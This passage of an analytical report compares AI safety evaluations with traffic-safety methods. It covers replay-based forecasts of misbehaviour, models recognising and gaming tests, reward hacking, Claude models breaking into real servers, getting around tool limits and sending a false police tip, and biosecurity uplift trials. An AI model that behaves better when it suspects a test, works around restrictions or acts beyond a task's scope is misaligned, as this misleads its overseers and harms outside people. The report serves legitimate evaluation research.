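Williams and colleagues also compared the replay with a harder baseline, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. This baseline is the equivalent of using crash history, and the result is much like Kansas City's. The replay gave the closer forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours. Williams and colleagues had predicted before the comparison that their method would do better overall, but it did not by the score they had chosen.

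They point out that the replay forecast better than the old rate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. This comparison favours the replay, because picking behaviours that changed a lot guarantees that the old rate will be a poor forecast. A developer also can't know in advance which behaviours will change that much.

The replay was more impressive at predicting the direction of change, which a forecast of no change can't do. Among behaviours with large changes, the researchers could compare the replay with OpenAI's standard tests in 13 cases. The replay was right in 12 of them, and the standard tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, were right in seven. Traffic engineers face the same kind of question when they want to know whether a new layout made a junction safer, and few traffic studies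 have answered it so directly.

The largest prediction error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced this mainly to differences between the replay software and the live service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The traffic simulators similarly left out conditions that lead to real crashes.

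Calculator hacking also provides some evidence that replays can reveal new problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. However, they ran that search after the release, and calculator hacking is only one fairly common behaviour.

Errors from the replay are easier to fix than errors from changes in what people ask. The researchers found that the rate of a behaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the system's instructions may explain part of this. They now think using only the most recent conversations would have improved the forecasts.

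The outcome in this study is still a grader's label, not harm to a person. Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison consistent, but any misbehaviour the grader overlooks is missing from both rates. The study also leaves out business customers, conversations with file attachments and users who don't let OpenAI use their data, so it provides little evidence about misbehaviour in those settings.

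Replay can't measure the rarest failures either. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the riskiest conversations and correcting for the uneven sample. Researchers could also measure elicitation probabilities on real conversations, which would give Jones and colleagues' method the realistic queries it lacked.

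Tasks in which a model uses many tools are harder to replay, because the files and websites it worked with may have changed. An unreleased model also shouldn't act on live systems during a safety test. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. A third model, shown a real session and an imitation, mistook the imitation for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original session, the code and past tool responses, the rate rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

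OpenAI and other companies usually can't share private conversations with outside researchers, so Williams and colleagues tried forecasting from WildChat, the public collection that Yu and colleagues used to estimate exposure. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They identified the better-behaved of two models 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Outsiders could therefore use public data for a rough check on a company's figures, at least for ordinary chat.

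### When a model recognises the test

Drivers can behave differently when they notice an observer, but a hidden camera solves that problem. AI tests are harder to disguise because the model reads the whole test. Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 could recognise a test. They showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or a real user. They also searched the original model's written reasoning for mentions of being tested or of how somebody would monitor or grade it.

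| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test when asked | Reasoning mentions being tested for alignment | Reasoning considers monitoring or grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| Coding test (SWE-bench) | 100% | 0% | 29% |
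| Mathematics test (AIME) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Scheming here means pursuing a hidden goal, and reward hacking means getting credit for a task without doing what the tester intended. When asked, the model recognised almost every test, often from obvious signs such as exam-style wording. It may not have been thinking about a test while it worked, though. The other two columns are better evidence of whether it was, but they cover only what the model wrote down.

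Recognition matters if it changes behaviour. Suppose a model treats a share *q* of its tasks as tests, misbehaves at rate *r*₁ in those tasks and at rate *r*₂ in the rest. Its overall rate is:

*q* × *r*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *r*₂

If the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but misbehaves in 1 per cent of other tasks, *r*₁ is 0 and *r*₂ is 0.01. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.01 per cent. If it mistakes 5 per cent of real tasks for tests, its rate in use will be 0.95 per cent, or 95 times as high. Adding more test prompts would make the testers' measurement more precise but would not remove this difference.

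Comparisons between models would also be unreliable. A later model that recognised 99.9 per cent of tests would have a measured rate of 0.001 per cent, which would look like a tenfold improvement even if it behaved just as badly with real users. A conflict count that predicts too few crashes can still show whether a junction has become safer, but a test score cannot be used this way if newer models are better at recognising tests.

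These figures are invented, and the size of the real effect is uncertain. OpenAI states that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Williams and colleagues found that in alignment tests, unlike in replayed conversations, reasoning about being tested fairly often appeared to affect the model's decisions. Replays help because models suspect a test about as often in them as in real use, but testers still need artificial tests for dangerous situations that real users have not yet created.

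A model can also behave worse because it believes nothing is real. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of cybersecurity tests in which the instructions described a simulation without internet access. The tests did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding with the firm that built them. Claude found real organisations' systems, treated them as part of the exercise and broke into them. When Anthropic later altered a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm.

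The mistaken belief therefore doesn't explain everything, but it does mean testers can't assume that a test always underestimates misbehaviour, the way near crashes seemed to underestimate the danger of drowsy driving.

### Incidents on real websites

There are now records of models taking unintended actions outside any simulation while browsing the web and running programs. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts such actions by Claude into four types: using a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a fee or access token to reach data, and using link-shortening services to avoid a limit on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

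The best-known case is a false tip about an unsolved murder, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms. On 18 July, it sent the Philadelphia police a tip saying it remembered seeing somebody who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam.

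Anthropic's report describes examples, but calculating a rate also requires the number of tasks that gave the model a chance to do the same thing. Anthropic should be able to count those tasks for its evaluations. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the company runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times.

Three related records do give the number of runs or transcripts. Willison quotes the July figures for the cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident and a much wider search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

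| Record | Events | Searched | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests, July report | 6 runs, in 3 incidents | 141,006 runs | 1 run in 23,500 |
| Wider search, September report | 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts | 1 incident in 120 million |
| UK institute's tests of Mythos 5 | 9 runs | 43 runs | 1 run in 5 |

These rates differ enormously because they use different measures of exposure. In most of the 481 million transcripts, Claude probably had no opportunity to break into anything. Anthropic's first scan selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and counting only those would make the rate one incident in 2.3 million. In the British tests, the institute deliberately allowed internet access and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Those 43 runs also covered very few situations, so the one-in-five rate applies to that kind of test, not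 to Claude in general.

The counts also depend on how thorough the search is. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which included the fourth incident. According to PyTorchKR, the company searched cybersecurity tests first, then tests that allowed internet access, and is now searching lower-risk records and internal use. The number of known cases could therefore rise even if the models' behaviour stays the same.

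Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident in its monitoring. This is sensible, but it prevents incidents that depend on that access, so fewer incidents in evaluations will not be evidence that the model behaves better. Anthropic also reports that new software blocked every case the company had described. This is a weak test because software built using those cases should block them, just as a crash formula should fit the intersections used to create it.

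Anthropic judged the October cases to have had minimal real-world impact and to be much less severe than the break-ins. It judged the break-ins mostly on the models' conduct. In September, it stressed that the models had stuck to the exercise, had not hidden what they did or worked with other agents, and had sometimes tried to stop. Intent is a different measure from damage, because a model with no bad intent can still do serious damage.

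The police tip illustrates the difference. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example text, and no detective wasted time on it, but only because of a spam filter. In a naturalistic driving study, this would resemble a near crash in which someone else's quick reaction prevented a collision. The police judged the response as well as the act, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

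A more useful record could start from persistence, Anthropic's term for Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task as given. Anthropic considers this the cause of most of these cases. Developers could count the tasks in which a model meets a restriction, the share of those tasks in which it works around the restriction, and the share of those workarounds that affect somebody outside the company. The count would measure exposure, and the second share would correspond to the crash-to-conflict ratio.

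### What the new reporting laws will provide

Companies choose which cases to include in voluntary reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. These laws should produce a dated record of very serious events, whether or not companies are willing to publish them.

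That record will be narrow. SB 53 covers deaths and injuries that result from tampering with or stealing a model, or from a developer losing control of one. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The last category covers cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The false police tip would probably not qualify, and in most cases a suicide after a conversation with a chatbot wouldn't either.

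Police record millions of crashes a year, but a state might receive only a handful of AI reports. If it received four in a year, the long-run rate could be anywhere from about one to ten a year, even with perfect reporting. California will publish only anonymised summaries, which will make it hard to compare one developer's incidents with its earlier test scores. The laws also don't require a count of the queries or tasks behind each report, so researchers would have to get those counts from the developers before they could calculate a harm rate.

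## Biology tests compared with trials in the laboratory

Nobody can ethically test whether an AI model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon, so researchers use substitute tasks. They measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with existing tools such as a search engine.

The cheapest substitute for measuring biological harm directly is a written test of biological knowledge. Troubleshooting questions about why an experiment failed, and exercises in planning a whole project on paper, are closer to practical work. In a laboratory trial, novices attempt harmless tasks that require some of the same skills as harmful ones. None of these measures the harm itself, which would also require intent, materials and a way of avoiding detection.

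Predicting harm from a written test score takes several steps, and each step loses information. Suppose written scores have a correlation of 0.7 with troubleshooting, troubleshooting with laboratory performance, and laboratory performance with harm, and that there are no other connections between them. Written scores then have a correlation of 0.7³, or 0.34, with harm, and account for about 12 per cent of the variation in it.

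### The 2025 laboratory trial

By early 2025, models were doing very well on the written tests. According to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That summer Active Site, a nonprofit organisation, ran a randomised trial to test whether novices could make practical use of such models.

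*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a laboratory trial with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what they could do rather than what their public versions would allow. Nobody gave the participants technical help, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

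The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without models (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models was 6.6 per cent, the true rate with them could be between about 1.6 and 17 per cent.

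Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Most expected more than the trial found. The median forecast was a success rate of 12 per cent without models and 27 per cent with them. Superforecasters came closest, at 8 and 16 per cent, and virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40. But the virologists' figures imply that models would multiply success by 1.3, which is nearer the trial's result than the superforecasters' 2.0. The virologists overestimated beginners' skill more than the models' effect, although with only 17 of them this may be chance.

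Written tests gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and did computer-based tasks with or without models, and those with models scored far higher. The table compares one result from that study with Anthropic's trial of written plans and two laboratory results.

| Measure | With a model | Without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
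| Virology Capabilities Test (written questions) | 27.7% | 5.1% | 5.4 |
| Score for a written plan, using Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 25% | 2.5 |
| Share who succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Share who completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

The ratio falls at every step towards practical work, but these studies had different participants and scoring, and some used different models. Easy tasks also limit the ratio, since a success rate of 55 per cent can't rise more than 1.8-fold. The laboratory gain still looks smaller when we compare odds, which have no such ceiling. Models multiplied the odds of success at growing cells by about 1.8, compared with 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) for the written and computer tasks as a whole.

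### Overstated tests or too small a trial

The written tests may have overstated how much a model helps. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The participants' experience fits this. Over the eight weeks, model users became less convinced that the models were helping, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. People who used models more heavily did no better at growing cells. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 survey of professional scientists, which also found that AI helped less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

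The trial may instead have been too small. Its designers had expected 18.8 per cent of people to finish without models and 40.4 per cent with them. Far fewer finished, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from a success rate of 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent. By the usual approximation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

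Several secondary results suggest that the models helped somewhat. Their users grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, a larger share of model users reached the step. These 22 comparisons are weaker evidence than independent ones would be, because the same people went through the steps in sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all five of the trial's tasks and estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

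Whether the trial was big enough depends on how large an effect would matter. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest designing such trials around the smallest uplift of concern, such as fivefold. The upper ends of both of Active Site's intervals are about 2.6, so the trial is reasonable evidence against a fivefold uplift for novices with mid-2025 models. It can't rule out a doubling, and small gains can compound over a long project. If a model multiplied someone's chance of success by 1.1 at each of ten independent steps, their chance of completing all ten would rise 2.6-fold.

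A later reanalysis for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND complicates both readings. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at the DNA task, which began with choosing materials, a step participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 model users as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, so a lack of manual skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

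Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of the 56 novices had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. The success rate for the practical part could therefore be as high as 41 per cent (12 in 29) rather than 21 per cent (12 in 56). The models had often given wrong advice. Some of the gap between tests and practice therefore arose while novices were still working on a computer, and better models could close that part without teaching anyone manual skill.

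The written tests seem to have overstated how much mid-2025 models helped beginners finish practical work. But the trial is weak evidence about modest effects, and the reanalysis makes it a poor guide to how much newer models would help.

### Newer models and later tests

The trial used models that are now outdated. Participants started with o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, among others, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back, and handle badly worded questions better. Forecasters who had seen the trial's result still expected little change if it were repeated in 2026, with a median forecast of 7 per cent for model users. No laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models appears to have been published, so the forecast remains untested.

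Developers' more recent trials mostly test only planning. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned a project on paper with either Beam or a competitor, Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant, but Reflection used it as one input to its release decision. The trial measured how much Beam adds to the help already available from Kimi K3, rather than to a search engine. Reflection is at an early stage of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

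Computer-based tests don't always overstate practical ability. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote control programs for a laboratory robot, and the robot completed a routine procedure in all three attempts, which was better than simulated tests had suggested. However, three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29 per cent. The laboratory test was also easier, because the researchers passed error messages back to the model until its program ran. Even so, a robot could remove the need for some of the manual skill that novices lack, and a trial of people working by hand would not measure that effect.

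Other new tests are designed to resemble laboratory work more closely, though they take place outside a laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, because charts chosen for scientific papers may hide how ambiguous real results are. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) describes one test in which a model predicts 21 unpublished experimental results and another that simulates a laboratory workflow. These tests should be harder to pass by recalling published answers, but researchers would still have to compare the scores with what people achieve in a laboratory.

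Some evaluations also ask participants how much the model helped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that 13 of 16 participants in one planning exercise thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2. Active Site's trial is a reason to be wary of such opinions, because over its eight weeks participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced.

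### Validating one harmless task against another

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to choose better harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. Researchers would first describe each task with 18 numbers, covering features such as its complexity, the knowledge and tools it needs, and the scale of harm it could lead to. They would use these numbers to calculate how similar tasks are, then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks and check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on the other. If the prediction held for pairs above a certain similarity, researchers would have grounds to trust a new harmless task as a substitute for a dangerous one that was at least that similar.

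This would improve on current practice, in which developers mostly choose their tasks by expert judgement. For example, a harmless planning exercise might predict performance on harmless laboratory tasks, which would save months of work.

The standard of proof is low, however. The paper's main text sets the standard at one task accounting for more than 25 per cent of the variation in the other, which requires a correlation above 0.5. Its appendix recommends a correlation of only 0.25, which accounts for about 6 per cent. The brake-light counts of the 1960s were a poor measure, yet their correlation of 0.458 would easily meet the second standard and almost meet the first. Even the lower standard would require about 62 pairs of tasks to distinguish a correlation of 0.25 from zero, and the paper's review of public evidence lists nine evaluations.

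The proposal also includes a formula for the probability that a substitute is valid, given its similarity S to the target:

P(valid) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β₀ − β₁ × S))

The worked example uses a similarity of 0.78 and assumes that β₀ is 0.75 and β₁ is 1.59, which gives a probability of 0.88 that the task is valid. With the same coefficients, a task with no similarity to the target would still have a 68 per cent chance of being valid. Vaccaro and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration and say that real ones must come from data. Another problem is that doubling all the weights in their similarity formula halves the score.

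The last step is the larger difficulty, because validating a substitute also requires measuring uplift on the target task, and researchers can't do that when the target is a biological attack. They can validate one harmless task against another and then assume that the same relationship holds for the attack, as traffic researchers do when they extend a curve from near misses to crashes. In the worked example, even the target is only a written plan. The two tasks differ by at most 0.2 on each of the 14 scales for skills, knowledge and resources, but by 0.4 to 0.6 on the four scales for risk. The difference in risk is hard to avoid, because a safe substitute has to be able to do less damage than the real task.

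Perfect knowledge of uplift on the dangerous task would still not give the amount of harm, which also depends on how many people try and how bad the result is:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × average damage

Uplift changes the second term directly. A capable model might also change the first by encouraging people to try who otherwise would not have, and no trial with recruited volunteers can measure that effect.

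For now, the only available estimates of how laboratory results translate into harm are opinions. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including accidental releases, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3 per cent at first and 0.2 per cent after the forecasters saw the trial's result. When told to imagine a future trial in which 25 per cent of people succeeded with models and 5 per cent without, they gave a median of 0.7 per cent. This imagined fivefold uplift in the laboratory therefore produced a risk estimate roughly double the original. But the forecasters disagreed widely. The middle half of their original forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range.

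### Safeguards without a conversion to harm

Developers still use these substitutes to set their safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it turned on stricter protections against biological misuse, including filters that block dangerous answers. Anthropic called this a precaution, taken because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would make such misuse easier for people with basic scientific training.

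The company's February 2026 risk report gives the scores behind such decisions. Anthropic had set a marker of 2.8-fold uplift in its planning trial, and Opus 4 reached 2.53. The score with the model had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. Even if the control score was exact, the uplift could have been anywhere from about 2.0 to 3.0, so the trial could not establish whether the model was above or below the marker. All the participants also made critical errors. A second marker was a score of 0.8 on two long virology tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.91 on one of them, while the highest score on the other for a model with lighter safeguards was 0.76. Nobody knows how much more dangerous a model that scores 0.80 is than one that scores 0.76, and Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to infer from these results how much a model would help a real attacker over several months.

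The judgement is no easier for later models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, says it is difficult to determine with full confidence whether the model could significantly help someone with basic training to make a known weapon, so the company treats the model as though it could.

This is defensible because the possible errors have very different costs. Anthropic's risk report cites an estimate that Covid-19 reduced world economic output by $13.8 trillion. Suppose safeguards cost $1 billion a year, including the cost of obstructing legitimate research. They would pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of a pandemic that costly by 1 in 13,800, without counting any lives saved. A developer can't measure such a small change, but only needs to judge whether the real reduction is likely to be larger. A quarter of the forecasters had originally put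 the whole risk of a large human-caused outbreak at 1 in 20,000 or less, so they could reasonably reject safeguards at this price if they considered only the economic losses.

The written tests are also better suited to ruling danger out than to confirming it. If novices with a model can't even draft a workable plan, they are unlikely to succeed in a laboratory, unless the model helps in some way the test doesn't cover. A high score is much less informative, since many practical obstacles remain. A developer who adds safeguards once a model passes the written tests will sometimes add them to a harmless model, but that is a less serious mistake than leaving a dangerous one without them. However, a test can no longer rule danger out once every model passes it. All the models in Anthropic's comparison beat the experts' 22.1 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, and the company now reports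 that score only to show the trend.

Precaution has been harder to apply to Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell below it, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company has also reworded the threshold. It used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers those that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. A model with the same test results could therefore cross the old threshold but not the new one.

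Anthropic restricted access to some advanced biology capabilities in Mythos 5 and 5.1, so its safeguards were more cautious than its formal judgement. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the higher threshold, but asks what score would have put it above. A developer can choose a cautious cutoff score without knowing how scores convert to harm. But unless it names that score before running the test, outsiders can't tell whether the result or the wording decided the outcome.
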